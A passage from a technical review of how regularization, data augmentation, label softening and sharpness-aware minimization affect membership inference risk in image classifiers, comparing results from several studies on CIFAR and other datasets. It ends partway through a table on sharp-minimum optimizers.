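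The second paper, *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2022), has a main result close to the opposite of what the citation suggests. To test whether larger models leak more, they trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on random sets of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 50 shadow models and 50 targets per experiment. Their attack used a separate loss threshold for each image. They measured its average success over all images and did not study vulnerable ones as a group.

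Among networks stopped at their best validation accuracy, wider ones made fewer errors and leaked more about which images they were trained on. As in the CIFAR-10 result above, test accuracy and membership risk rose together. With further training, the risk kept growing after the test error had levelled off, because losses on training images fell faster than losses on other images.

They then changed the stopping rule so that every network stopped at the same level of membership risk. Wider networks reached that level in fewer epochs and were more accurate. When they stopped every network at the same test error instead, the wider networks leaked less. The pattern also held for networks trained with DP-SGD, where they adjusted the amount of noise instead of the stopping time. A larger network with enough regularization could therefore improve both accuracy and privacy.

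Tan and colleagues back this up with a theory of logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, trained with a penalty on large weights. Let z₀ be the log-odds that the model would give an example's positive class if it had not trained on that example, and let z be the log-odds after training on it. With very many parameters and examples, the two are related by

z = z₀ + γ(y − p),

where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, p is the probability that corresponds to z, and γ measures how strongly training pulls a prediction towards its label.

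If γ = 2, training on a positive example that the model would otherwise have given a probability of 88% raises that probability to 90%, which increases the log-odds by 0.2. Training on a positive example that it would have given only 27% raises the probability to 50%, which increases the log-odds by 1. The formula gives a mathematical reason why poorly predicted examples leave a clearer trace, and why a technique that lowers γ protects members.

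According to the theory, if the number of parameters per training example grows without limit while the penalty stays fixed, γ grows too, and even a single loss threshold eventually separates members from non-members perfectly. Regularization therefore has to increase with model size to prevent this.

Tan and colleagues compared networks while holding either accuracy or risk constant. The CIFAR-10 sequence instead compares a model with 71% test accuracy to one with 92%, so it cannot show whether the stacked techniques worsen the trade-off between accuracy and risk. A developer who needs 85% accuracy could train with all six techniques and stop sooner, possibly at a lower AUC than any model in the sequence with similar accuracy. Such tuning is delicate, and Tan and colleagues advise against relying on early stopping alone, especially for medical data. They also tested TPR only at an FPR of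 1% and with one loss threshold for all images, so their attack could have missed unusual images that the networks still exposed.

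## Data augmentation and softened labels

In Hassanpour and colleagues' experiments, augmentation alone made a CIFAR-10 model more accurate and left the attack's AUC unchanged. In other experiments, augmentation sometimes raised membership risk and sometimes cut it to a small fraction of its former level. The results differ partly because of the attacks used, since an attacker can query the model with the same kinds of augmented copies it trained on.

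### How altered copies expose a member

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each member's original image. Training with augmentation also lowers it on altered copies, such as the image shifted two pixels to the left, shifted up or mirrored. The model's predictions therefore tend to stay consistent across altered copies of a member. They stay consistent across altered copies of a non-member only if the model has learned to ignore such changes in general.

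Here are invented probabilities for the correct class from a model that trained on shifted copies.

| Image queried | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Shifted left | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Shifted right | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Shifted up | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Shifted down | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Correct predictions | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

An attacker who queries only the original images ranks the non-member higher, but the averages reverse that order. Even an attacker who sees only the predicted labels can notice the mistake on the copy shifted down.

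Augmentation also hinders the attacker. The network must fit many versions of each image, so it usually fits the original less tightly. It also learns to handle shifts in any image, which makes its predictions on non-members steadier. Each query then reveals less about membership, but the attacker has more useful queries to make. Augmentation can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which effect is larger.

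### Experiments in which augmentation raised the risk

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack on classifiers that return only a predicted label. The attacker queries the original image along with either two rotated copies or 4d shifted ones, where d is the total shift in pixels. For d = 5, there are 20 shifted copies, including one moved three pixels right and two down. The attacker records which queries the model labels correctly and feeds this list to a classifier trained on the outputs of a shadow model.

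Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images and included every shifted copy in every epoch. With shifts of five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. An attack based on confidence values became weaker, as did one that measures how much an image must change before its predicted label changes. The augmentation attack became stronger, and was more accurate than the confidence attack had been on the model trained without augmentation. The researchers explain that a model can overfit less on the original images while overfitting more on the altered ones. The usual accuracy gap misses this because it covers only the originals.

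Several features of this experiment favour the attacker. To show the maximum leakage, the team used queries that exactly matched the copies used in training, and the attack worked best when the attacker correctly guessed the size of the shifts. The training set was also only a twentieth the size of CIFAR-10's, and in the team's tests without augmentation, all of their attacks weakened as the training set grew.

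The evaluation measured the attacks by overall accuracy, and they flagged nearly every member. The result therefore shows that typical images became easier to detect, but it does not show that an attacker could confidently identify particular people.

The team also attacked a stronger residual network, trained with a recipe that reaches 96% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The recipe combines random flips, shifts of up to four pixels, weight decay and cutout, which masks a random square of the image. With 1,000 altered copies per image, the augmentation attack matched or beat the confidence attack. This supports the value of querying altered copies. But the full recipe raised training accuracy more than test accuracy, which widened the accuracy gap, so the test doesn't show risk rising as the gap shrinks.

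*How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) gives the attacker losses instead of labels. It derives the best possible attack on a model trained with augmentation, which uses the whole set of losses on an image's altered copies. The order of the copies carries no information, so the practical version summarizes the set by its moments, such as the average loss and the average squared loss. Against a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the attacks had these accuracies:

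| Training | Attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | One loss per image | 62.9% |
| Ten altered copies per image | One loss per image | 61.9% |
| Ten altered copies per image | Moments of the losses on the copies | 70.1% |

Augmentation raised the risk by seven points when measured with the attack on the set of copies, though the single-loss attack alone would suggest a slight reduction. The attack on the set of copies became less successful as the number of copies per image grew, which is expected if the network fits each copy less tightly when there are more of them.

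### Experiments in which augmentation lowered the risk

Most developers randomly alter each image every time it is used, rather than training on a short, fixed list of copies. A common method adds a border of four pixels to a CIFAR image, crops it back to its original size at a random position and mirrors it half the time. This gives 9 × 9 positions and two orientations, or 162 possible versions. Over 100 epochs, each version appears less than once on average, so the model has little chance to fit any one of them closely.

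He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, used this recipe with four network architectures, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also tried random augmentation, which applies two alterations chosen at random from a larger set. These are averages over the four architectures:

| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the best existing attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 82.8% |
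| Cropping and flipping | 84.1% | 66.9% |
| Random augmentation | 85.2% | 59.9% |

They then built an attack that queries the model with ten cropped and flipped copies of an image and takes the three highest probabilities from each. Using ten copies instead of a single query raised the attack's accuracy from 63.6% to 67.8% against models trained with cropping and flipping, and from 56.0% to 56.9% against models trained with random augmentation. Both results are far below the 82.8% that an attacker could reach without augmentation. However, the copies did not match the alterations used in random augmentation, so a better-matched attack might be more accurate against those models.

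On CIFAR-100, a single-query attack was 97.5% accurate against a model trained without augmentation. The attack that queries augmented copies of an image was 89.3% accurate against a model trained with cropping and flipping, and 71.0% accurate against one trained with random augmentation. He and colleagues therefore agree with the earlier studies that querying copies helps the attacker, but not that augmentation left the model more exposed overall.

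Li and colleagues found a similar fall with LiRA in ResNet-18 networks trained on about 30,000 images. Cropping and flipping reduced TPR at 0.1% FPR from 20.35% to 8.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.26% to 34.17% on CIFAR-100, even though the attacker queried ten altered copies of each image. Test accuracy rose by 10 and 16 points, respectively. All of these networks still classified every training image correctly, so augmentation can weaken the evidence of membership without causing errors on the training images.

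Querying copies as well as the original image made LiRA less successful against networks trained without cropping and flipping. Such a network probably responds to a shifted copy of a member almost as it would to a new image, so including the copy's score weakens the evidence from the original.

Rahmani and colleagues found the largest reduction, also using LiRA, ResNet-18 and 30,000 CIFAR images. Their CIFAR-Policy setting is a set of image alterations designed for the CIFAR datasets.

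| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 23.5 | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.49% | 22.7 | 9.95% |
| Mirroring | 98.75% | 72.59% | 26.2 | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-Policy | 99.4% | 80.75% | 18.7 | 2.91% |
| Cropping | 95.75% | 84.26% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| Cropping and mirroring | 92.93% | 82.43% | 10.5 | 0.33% |
| All combined | 94.94% | 89.15% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

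With no augmentation, the attack identifies almost 5,900 of the 30,000 members, with about 30 false alarms. With all the techniques combined, it identifies about 54. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the improvement to better generalization, but the mirroring result does not fit that explanation well. Mirroring lowered test accuracy by four points and widened the generalization gap, yet TPR fell by more than three quarters. Cutout halved TPR without changing test accuracy.

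They also tested whether an attacker does better by knowing the training recipe and using it for the shadow models. This made the attack up to five times as successful against CIFAR-Policy alone, but less successful against the full combination. They suggest that several layers of randomness are hard to reproduce and that augmentation hides which images are difficult.

The first reason is not fully convincing, since LiRA needs shadow models with the right distribution of outputs, which doesn't require training them on the exact altered copies that the target saw. A TPR of 0.18% is also so close to the 0.1% expected from guessing that small errors in the estimated distributions could matter. An attacker who knows the recipe can still train ordinary shadow models if those work better. The description of the experiment does not mention queries with altered copies, which gave the attacks in the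 earlier studies their main advantage.

The table may also understate the risk from CIFAR-Policy, because Rahmani and colleagues do not say which kind of shadow model they used for each row. If they used ordinary shadow models, a fivefold increase would bring the TPR to about 15%, not much below the TPR without augmentation.

### Why noise, cutout and colour changes did little

Cropping and flipping are now so common that Li and colleagues used them as the baseline and tested the effect of adding other methods. Noise, cutout and colour jitter (random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) had almost no effect on LiRA's success.

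| Added to cropping and flipping | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8% | 8.20% | 70.3% | 34.17% |
| Noise | 92.6% | 8.33% | 69.7% | 33.83% |
| Cutout | 93.1% | 7.71% | 70.3% | 34.71% |
| Colour jitter | 92.7% | 8.24% | 70.3% | 34.19% |

These differences are about as small as the variation among the ten target models in each group. Memorization scores are consistent with the attack results, as the scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images were similar with and without colour jitter.

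The result applies to mild alterations. The team tried many strengths and kept those that gave relatively high test accuracy, which for noise and jitter were the weakest tried. Stronger noise might have protected members better, but with lower accuracy.

Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested seven augmentation methods and differential privacy on three image classification tasks, using two attacks. Augmentation chosen to raise accuracy did not reduce membership inference risk. Reducing the risk required augmentation so strong that it lowered accuracy. They also devised loss-rank-correlation, a measure of how similarly two methods affect a model's losses. By this measure, strong augmentation resembled training for less time.

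In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose by 15 points as the attack weakened, so protection does not always reduce accuracy. But their baseline model was trained on only 10,000 images without augmentation, which left a lot of room for improvement. A developer who already crops and flips training images should expect much less improvement from adding another mild alteration.

### Label smoothing creates a pattern to look for

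In the version of label smoothing that Li and colleagues used, with n classes and strength ε, the target is

1 − (n − 1)ε/n for the correct class and ε/n for each of the others.

They set ε to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which makes the target 82% for the correct class and 2% for each of the other nine. On CIFAR-100 they used 0.3, so the correct class gets 70.3% and each of the other 99 gets 0.3%.

The loss is lowest when the output matches the target exactly, so training pushes the outputs for all members of a class towards the same pattern of probabilities. Training affects the outputs for non-members only indirectly, so their probabilities usually vary more.

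The probabilities for the other nine classes can also help reveal whether an image was in the training set. A model trained with label smoothing learns to give a training image of a cat 2% for dog and 2% for lorry. For a cat it has not seen, it might give 10% for dog and almost nothing for lorry. He and colleagues attribute the higher risk to this difference. They report that Kaya and Dumitras, who found that label smoothing "consistently amplifies the risk", reached a similar explanation.

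Smoothing can lower the model's confidence on members and still make them easier to detect, because their outputs also become less spread out. An attacker who knows this pattern can treat a probability of 95% as evidence that an image was not in the training set.

The measured effects are mixed. Purchase100 in the table is a collection of shopping records and SVHN a collection of photographed house numbers.

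| Study and dataset | Measure of attack success | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalil and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | AUC | 60.27% | 67.33% | −1.4 |
| Khalil and colleagues, Purchase100 | AUC | 57.27% | 59.43% | +1.0 |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | accuracy of best attack | 97.6% | 98.8% | +1.2 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR | 8.20% | 5.22% | +0.1 |
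| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR | 34.17% | 39.21% | +1.9 |
| Li and colleagues, SVHN | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR | 5.27% | 7.89% | +1.1 |

Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN are among the clearest cases in which generalization improved while membership inference risk rose. Test accuracy increased, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed (from 29.7 to 27.8 points on CIFAR-100), and a strong attack identified more members. Khalil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result is a weaker example because smoothing made that model less accurate on new images.

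The two studies seem to contradict each other on CIFAR-10 because they used different attacks. Khalil and colleagues used simple attacks based on loss and entropy. When Li and colleagues attacked their own CIFAR-10 models with a threshold on the highest confidence, smoothing also made that attack more successful. Only LiRA became weaker, mainly at very low false-positive rates. Its balanced accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.3%, while its TPR at 0.001% FPR fell from 2.45% to 0.14%.

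One possible reason is that smoothing limits how far a member can stand out. If many easy non-members also reach the 82% pattern, an attacker finds few outputs that only a member could have produced. This would happen more often on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy is 93%, than on CIFAR-100, where it is 72%. SVHN does not fit this explanation. It also has ten classes and a test accuracy above 92%, yet smoothing raised the risk there. That experiment used a different network, so the dataset may not be the reason.

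Label smoothing changed LiRA's TPR in the same direction with or without cropping and flipping. Without them, smoothing lowered the TPR from 20.35% to 14.48% on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 54.26% to 69.71% on CIFAR-100. These figures may understate how much smoothed models leak, because LiRA uses only the probability of the correct class and ignores how evenly the model spreads the remaining probability over the other classes.

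He et al. used extreme label smoothing by default, with a target of only 20% for the correct class, and their attack on CIFAR-100 was already almost perfect without smoothing. Their experiment therefore cannot show how much ordinary smoothing adds to the risk of a well-trained model, and it is useful mainly for its explanation.

### Distillation, mixup and disturbed labels

Other ways of softening labels give different targets to images in the same class. Distillation first trains an auxiliary network on the ordinary labels, then trains the final model on that network's probabilities. Dividing the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax makes these probabilities more even. At a temperature of 3, which Li and colleagues used, the probabilities for the three-class photograph from earlier would change from 84% cat, 11% dog and 4% horse to 53%, 27% and 20%.

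Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same random proportion. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with those percentages. Disturblabel randomly replaces some labels with wrong ones during training.

The table gives LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR in Li and colleagues' experiments, with and without cropping and flipping.

| Added technique | CIFAR-10, with cropping and flipping | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-100, with cropping and flipping | CIFAR-100, without |
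|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.20% | 20.35% | 34.17% | 54.26% |
| Distillation | 7.04% | 12.79% | 28.70% | 56.45% |
| Mixup | 5.17% | 16.53% | 32.73% | 75.88% |
| Disturbed labels | 5.88% | 16.26% | 19.53% | 56.30% |

Distillation had the best combination of accuracy and protection. With cropping and flipping, it gave the highest test accuracy on both datasets, 93.2% and 72.6%, and also lowered TPR. On CIFAR-100 it improved accuracy about as much as label smoothing did, but it lowered the risk, which label smoothing raised. Its targets differ from image to image, so there is no single pattern for the attacker to look for. However, the auxiliary network was trained on the same members and may pass on some of what it memorized about them.

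Mixup's effect can depend heavily on the baseline. Adding it to cropping and flipping slightly lowered TPR on CIFAR-100 and raised test accuracy by about one point, but using it alone raised TPR from 54% to 76% and lowered accuracy by almost five points. The results without augmentation vary a lot across the ten target models, but the 22-point increase in TPR is about twice their standard deviation of nearly 11 points.

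On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified only about half as many members with disturbed labels as with label smoothing, even though both methods minimize nearly the same loss on average. The team disturbed the labels by replacing 30% of them with wrong ones, so the average label over many epochs was about 70% for the correct class and 0.3% for each of the others, almost exactly the smoothed target. Because cross-entropy loss depends linearly on the label, nearly equal average labels give nearly equal average losses.

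Disturbed labels differ from smoothing mainly because they are random. Smoothing gives the model the same target each time, while disturbed labels sometimes push it towards a wrong class and sometimes back. This noise makes it harder for the model to learn a distinctive output for each member, somewhat as the noise in DP-SGD does, but without a formal guarantee. Disturbing the labels also lowered the memorization scores of many atypical images, while test accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 70.3% to 69.9%.

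Disturbing the labels protects training images only if the wrong labels keep changing, because a model can memorize a wrong label that stays the same. Even then, it did not lower the attack's true positive rate on CIFAR-100 when the network trained without cropping and flipping. That network still classified 100% of its training images correctly, compared with 98% when it also trained on cropped and flipped copies. Disturbing the labels apparently helped only when the network could no longer fit every training image.

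### When augmentation protects and when it does not

Li and colleagues and Rahmani and colleagues both attacked ResNet-18 networks trained on about 30,000 images with cropping and flipping, but the TPR was 8.20% in Li and colleagues' experiment and 0.33% in Rahmani and colleagues'. How completely the networks fit their training images also explains much of this difference. Li and colleagues' networks classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, while the corresponding network in Rahmani and colleagues' experiment misclassified 7% of its training images.

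Rahmani and colleagues also attacked a network without augmentation at a point in training when it classified 93.6% of its members correctly. Together, the two studies let readers compare how augmentation and incomplete fitting affect TPR at 0.1% FPR.

| | All members classified correctly | About 93% classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 20.35% (Li), 19.56% (Rahmani) | 4.6% (Rahmani) |
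| Cropping and flipping | 8.20% (Li) | 0.33% (Rahmani) |

Each change alone reduced the risk, and the two together reduced it far more. The studies agree closely in the first cell, which suggests that their attacks were about equally strong on ordinary models, but the comparison is rough because the training procedures differed.

Incomplete fitting lowers test accuracy. With cropping and flipping, Li and colleagues' networks reached 92.8% test accuracy, compared with 82.4% for Rahmani and colleagues' network. Even the full combination of augmentations, with a TPR of 0.18%, reached only 89.2%. A developer who trains for longer to recover that accuracy may lose much of the protection. This supports Kaya and Dumitras's comparison of strong augmentation with shorter training, although the lower left cell shows that augmentation also helps when the model fits all its members.

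The attacker's queries matter most when training repeats a small set of augmented copies. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on the same 21 versions of each image in every epoch, and *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* used ten copies per image. In both cases, an attacker who queried similar copies did better than one attacking a model trained without augmentation. When training used fresh random crops, querying copies still helped the attacker, but not enough to cancel the protection from the crops.

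Training-set size probably contributes too. Augmentation raised the risk with 2,500 images and lowered it with 10,000 and 30,000, but those experiments also differed in their networks, attacks and choice of augmented copies. A clinic with a few thousand photographs should not assume that the results from 30,000 images apply to its own model. To measure its own risk, it would have to run membership inference attacks on the finished model, at the accuracy it intends to use, with copies made with its own augmentation recipe.

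## Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes the weights at which training computes the gradient, but not the images or labels. It usually makes a classifier more accurate. In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found that SAM also makes members easier to identify, with both simple thresholds and LiRA. A 2025 study reached the opposite conclusion on one of the same datasets.

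### The objective and the two-step update

Ordinary training, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), looks for weights w with a low training loss L(w). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced this goal with

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε),

usually with weight decay added. Here ε is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest change considered, so training minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of the chosen weights.

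Suppose the loss has two valleys and ρ is 0.05. The steep valley has a loss of 0 at the bottom and 0.125 at a distance of 0.05. The flat valley has a loss of 0.01 at the bottom and 0.015 at the same distance. The steep valley is better by the ordinary measure (0 against 0.01), but the flat one is much better by SAM's (0.015 against 0.125).

Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so SAM estimates it from the gradient. Each update works like this:

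1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary training step using g′ instead of g.

The exact gradient of the objective also includes terms for how the worst nearby point moves when w changes. Foret and colleagues dropped these terms to save time, and in an early test the method did worse with them included. Each update still needs two gradients instead of one, so they let the SGD runs train for up to twice as many epochs to compensate. Even so, SAM cut a Wide ResNet's test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100.

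### Why flat regions are associated with generalization

The training images are only a sample, so the loss over all possible images is a slightly shifted version of the training loss. In a steep valley a small shift can raise the loss a lot, while in a flat one it makes little difference. Foret and colleagues prove that under some technical conditions, with high probability,

loss on new images ≤ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²),

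where h is an increasing function. The bound concerns the average loss on new images. It puts no limit on how recognizable the training images are.

Another argument, based on simplicity, suggests that SAM should reduce leakage. If the loss stays low when the weights change a little, the weights can be written with less precision, and *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) calls such a model simple in the sense that it has a short description. A short description would seem to leave less room for details of individual photographs.

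Neither argument is secure. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the measured sharpness but leaves every output the same. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) concludes that even sharpness measures unaffected by this rescaling are poor indicators of generalization in modern networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that flat minima may generalize badly when there is little training data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that regularized networks, including some trained with SAM, often ended in sharper minima and could still generalize better. SAM's gains in accuracy are therefore better established than the usual explanation for them.

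### SAM compared with ordinary training

Kim and colleagues drew 256 random halves of each dataset and trained a network on each half. They used one network as the target and the others as shadow models, ran LiRA and RMIA, and averaged the results over ten splits. For the CIFAR datasets the networks were 16-layer Wide ResNets, each trained on 25,000 images. The January 2026 version of the study gives these results:

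| Dataset and attack | Test accuracy, SGD → SAM | AUC, SGD → SAM | TPR at 0.1% FPR, SGD → SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LiRA | 92.3% → 93.1% | 73.0% → 76.4% | 8.8% → 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, RMIA | 92.3% → 93.1% | 71.4% → 74.9% | 4.8% → 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100, LiRA | 67.7% → 69.1% | 92.6% → 93.7% | 27.0% → 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, RMIA | 67.7% → 69.1% | 90.4% → 91.6% | 21.0% → 23.4% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA correctly identified about 2,200 of the SGD network's 25,000 training images and about 3,125 of the SAM network's, with about 25 false positives in each case. If both networks fitted all their training images, as such networks usually do, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed from 7.7 points with SGD to 6.9 with SAM. The LiRA results are much stronger evidence that SAM raises membership inference risk than the small AUC rise Hassanpour and colleagues saw when they added SAM last, because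 the attacks are better and the optimizer is the only intended difference.

The offline attacks gave a similar picture. Offline LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.1% to 7.0%.

Kim and colleagues also tested SAM on EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs that clinicians graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. With a ResNet-18, SAM raised test accuracy from 73.7% to 75.4%. It also raised the accuracy of a confidence threshold attack from 73.4% to 77.1%, and that of an attack using a small neural network from 73.6% to 77.7%. These increases are larger than those on the CIFAR datasets. But the researchers ran no shadow-model attacks on the retinal photographs and reported no TPR at a low FPR, so the results do not show how many patients an attacker could identify with confidence.

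In the main results, attacks did better against SAM than against SGD in all but four comparisons, though often by only a point or so. Two of the exceptions were on Texas-100, a table of hospital discharge records. With SAM, RMIA's TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 2.9% to 2.8%, although its AUC rose, and the neural-network attack's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 59.6%. In the other two, the attack did no better than guessing with either optimizer. These were the neural-network attack on CIFAR-10 and offline LiRA on Purchase100, which identified only 0.1% of members.

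The pattern also holds for networks other than the Wide ResNet. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SAM raised test accuracy by 0.3 points, while the best simple attack became three points more accurate. With InceptionV4, a deeper network, test accuracy rose by 2.2 points and attack accuracy by 3.6.

### Which images SAM memorizes

Kim and colleagues suggest that SAM improves accuracy partly by memorizing more images that are unusual but correctly labelled, the rare subtypes in Feldman's long-tail argument. To test this, they calculated memorization scores for CIFAR-100 networks trained with SAM and compared them with Feldman and Zhang's published scores for SGD.

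Fewer images had memorization scores near zero under SAM than under SGD, and the difference was spread over the rest of the range rather than concentrated at the top. Among the tiger images, those that SAM memorized more than SGD included close-ups of the head, tigers in water and several tigers in one picture. Images that both methods memorized strongly were more unusual, such as a tiger with shiny paws against a black background. Learning a close-up of a head helps the model classify other close-ups, but learning the shiny paws is less useful because they will probably never appear again.

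This fits Foret and colleagues' earlier finding that SAM handles wrong labels in the training data about as well as methods designed for that purpose. A method that simply memorized every training example more strongly would do badly in such a test.

Influence scores, which measure how much one training image helps a network classify a particular test image, support the same conclusion. Strong influence was concentrated in images with the highest memorization scores when networks were trained with SGD, but it was spread more evenly with SAM, and images with scores between about 0.6 and 0.85 had more influence.

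Kim and colleagues then sorted the test images by how evenly the training images of their class influenced them. SAM was clearly more accurate than SGD on the most atypical group, which contained 1,924 test images whose predictions depended on a handful of training images. SGD was very slightly more accurate on 2,153 test images that no single training image influenced.

The SGD memorization scores came from another team's experiment, which weakens the comparison because any difference in the networks or training settings would also change the scores. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the rise among weakly memorized images. When two sets of scores agree imperfectly, images with low scores in one set tend to score somewhat higher in the other, even if neither set is higher overall. This effect doesn't explain the smaller number of near-zero scores. Recalculating the SGD scores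 with the same code would address both problems.

The tiger example has also not been linked to the attack results. If SAM exposes members by memorizing rare subtypes, most of the roughly 900 additional CIFAR-10 members that LiRA identified should come from such subtypes. Comparing LiRA's results image by image under the two optimizers would show whether they do.

### Less spread on unseen images

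The other proposed cause is high confidence on non-members. Kim and colleagues examined the confidence threshold attack and found that SGD networks made more extremely confident predictions than SAM networks on images they had not trained on, whether or not the predictions were right. The attack's threshold was typically around 92%, so it mistook those images for members. It made fewer of these errors against SAM networks.

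They explain this with the tiger example. Suppose a network recognizes tigers mainly by orange fur with stripes. To classify unusual tigers from that one feature, it has to give the feature a very large weight, so small differences in the fur produce large differences in confidence. A network that also uses features of the head, the water or white fur can give each of them a smaller weight, and its outputs on new images vary less. Large weights on one feature make the loss steep, which SAM penalizes.

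The AUC formula from earlier gives an idea of how much this could matter. The values are invented.

| | Difference of means | σ_in | σ_out | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| SAM, less spread in both groups | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 2.9% |
| SAM, less spread among non-members only | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 7.8% |

In the middle row, the average difference between members and non-members fell by 10% and the attack improved, because the spread fell by 25%.

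The last row is closer to what Kim and colleagues describe. AUC barely changes, but TPR at the strict setting more than quadruples because an attacker can set the threshold lower without flagging more non-members. A developer who watched both the accuracy gap and AUC would see almost no sign of this increase.

Kim and colleagues observed less variation among images, which helps an attack with a single threshold. LiRA depends instead on how much models trained without an image disagree about it, and SAM may well reduce this too. Calculating σ_out for the same images under both optimizers would test this directly, and the 256 shadow models needed already exist.

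### The proof for linear models

Kim and colleagues support this mechanism with a proof about linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. There are far more features than training examples, and many different weights fit every training label exactly. The proof represents SGD by the exact fit with the smallest ‖θ‖², where θ is the list of weights. It represents SAM by the exact fit that minimizes

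‖θ‖² + η θᵀΣθ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and η is a small positive number. With a squared loss, Σ is also the curvature of the average loss over the whole population, so the added term stands for sharpness.

The argument has four steps:

1. Both models fit the training data exactly, so a member's output equals its label under either one. Any threshold on the size of the output catches the same share of members.
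2. The features are normally distributed with mean zero. A new example's output is therefore normal too, with mean zero and variance θᵀΣθ.
3. As η rises from zero, this variance initially falls at the rate 2‖(I − P)Σθ₀‖², where θ₀ is the SGD solution and P projects onto the directions that the training examples span. The proof assumes that this rate does not vanish and that ‖θ₀‖ stays bounded.
4. With a smaller variance, fewer non-members exceed any given threshold. TPR is unchanged and FPR is lower everywhere, so the whole ROC curve rises.

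The result also covers a likelihood-ratio attack, because in this setting the likelihood ratio depends only on the size of the output.

For example, suppose there are two independent features, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the only training example has both features equal to 1 and a label of 2. Weights of 1 and 1 have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit this example exactly. With η = 1, the penalty moves the weights to 0.57 and 1.43, which fit it just as well but rely less on the feature that varies more. The standard deviation of the output on new examples falls from 2.24 to 1.83. An attacker who flags every output with an absolute value of 2 or more still flags the training example, but the false positive rate falls from 37% to 27%.

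The variance falls almost by construction, because the penalty θᵀΣθ is itself that variance. In this linear model, however, SAM does not apply such a penalty. The squared training loss has the same curvature whatever the weights are, so Foret and colleagues' objective has the same value at every exact fit. Each SAM update here is also a weighted sum of training inputs, as each SGD update is, so if both methods start from zero weights and reach an exact fit, they end at the same solution. The proof shows what follows if a method lowers the variance on new examples without changing members' outputs, but it does not derive that effect from SAM's update.

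In deep networks, curvature depends on the weights, so SAM can favour some exact fits over others, which supports the argument. But these networks do not give members identical outputs under both optimizers, which weakens it. The extension of the proof to attacks like LiRA also assumes that, for a given image, the outputs of models trained without it are centred on the decision boundary, so those models could only guess its class. CIFAR-10 networks classify more than 90% of new images correctly, so this assumption is reasonable for an unusual photograph but wrong for most images.

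The measured ROC curves agree with the theorem's prediction. SAM's curve lies above SGD's over nearly the whole range in most of the experiments. However, greater memorization of members could produce the same curves, so they do not show that reduced variance is the cause.

### Other flat minima, and sharp ones

Kim and colleagues tried two variants of SAM. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) adjusts the neighbourhood to the scale of the weights, and GSAM also shrinks the difference between the worst nearby loss and the loss at the current weights. They also built an optimizer called Sharp to find sharp minima. The table shows the accuracy of the confidence threshold attack.

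| Optimizer | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 92.9% | 52.9% | 76.1% | 59.7% |
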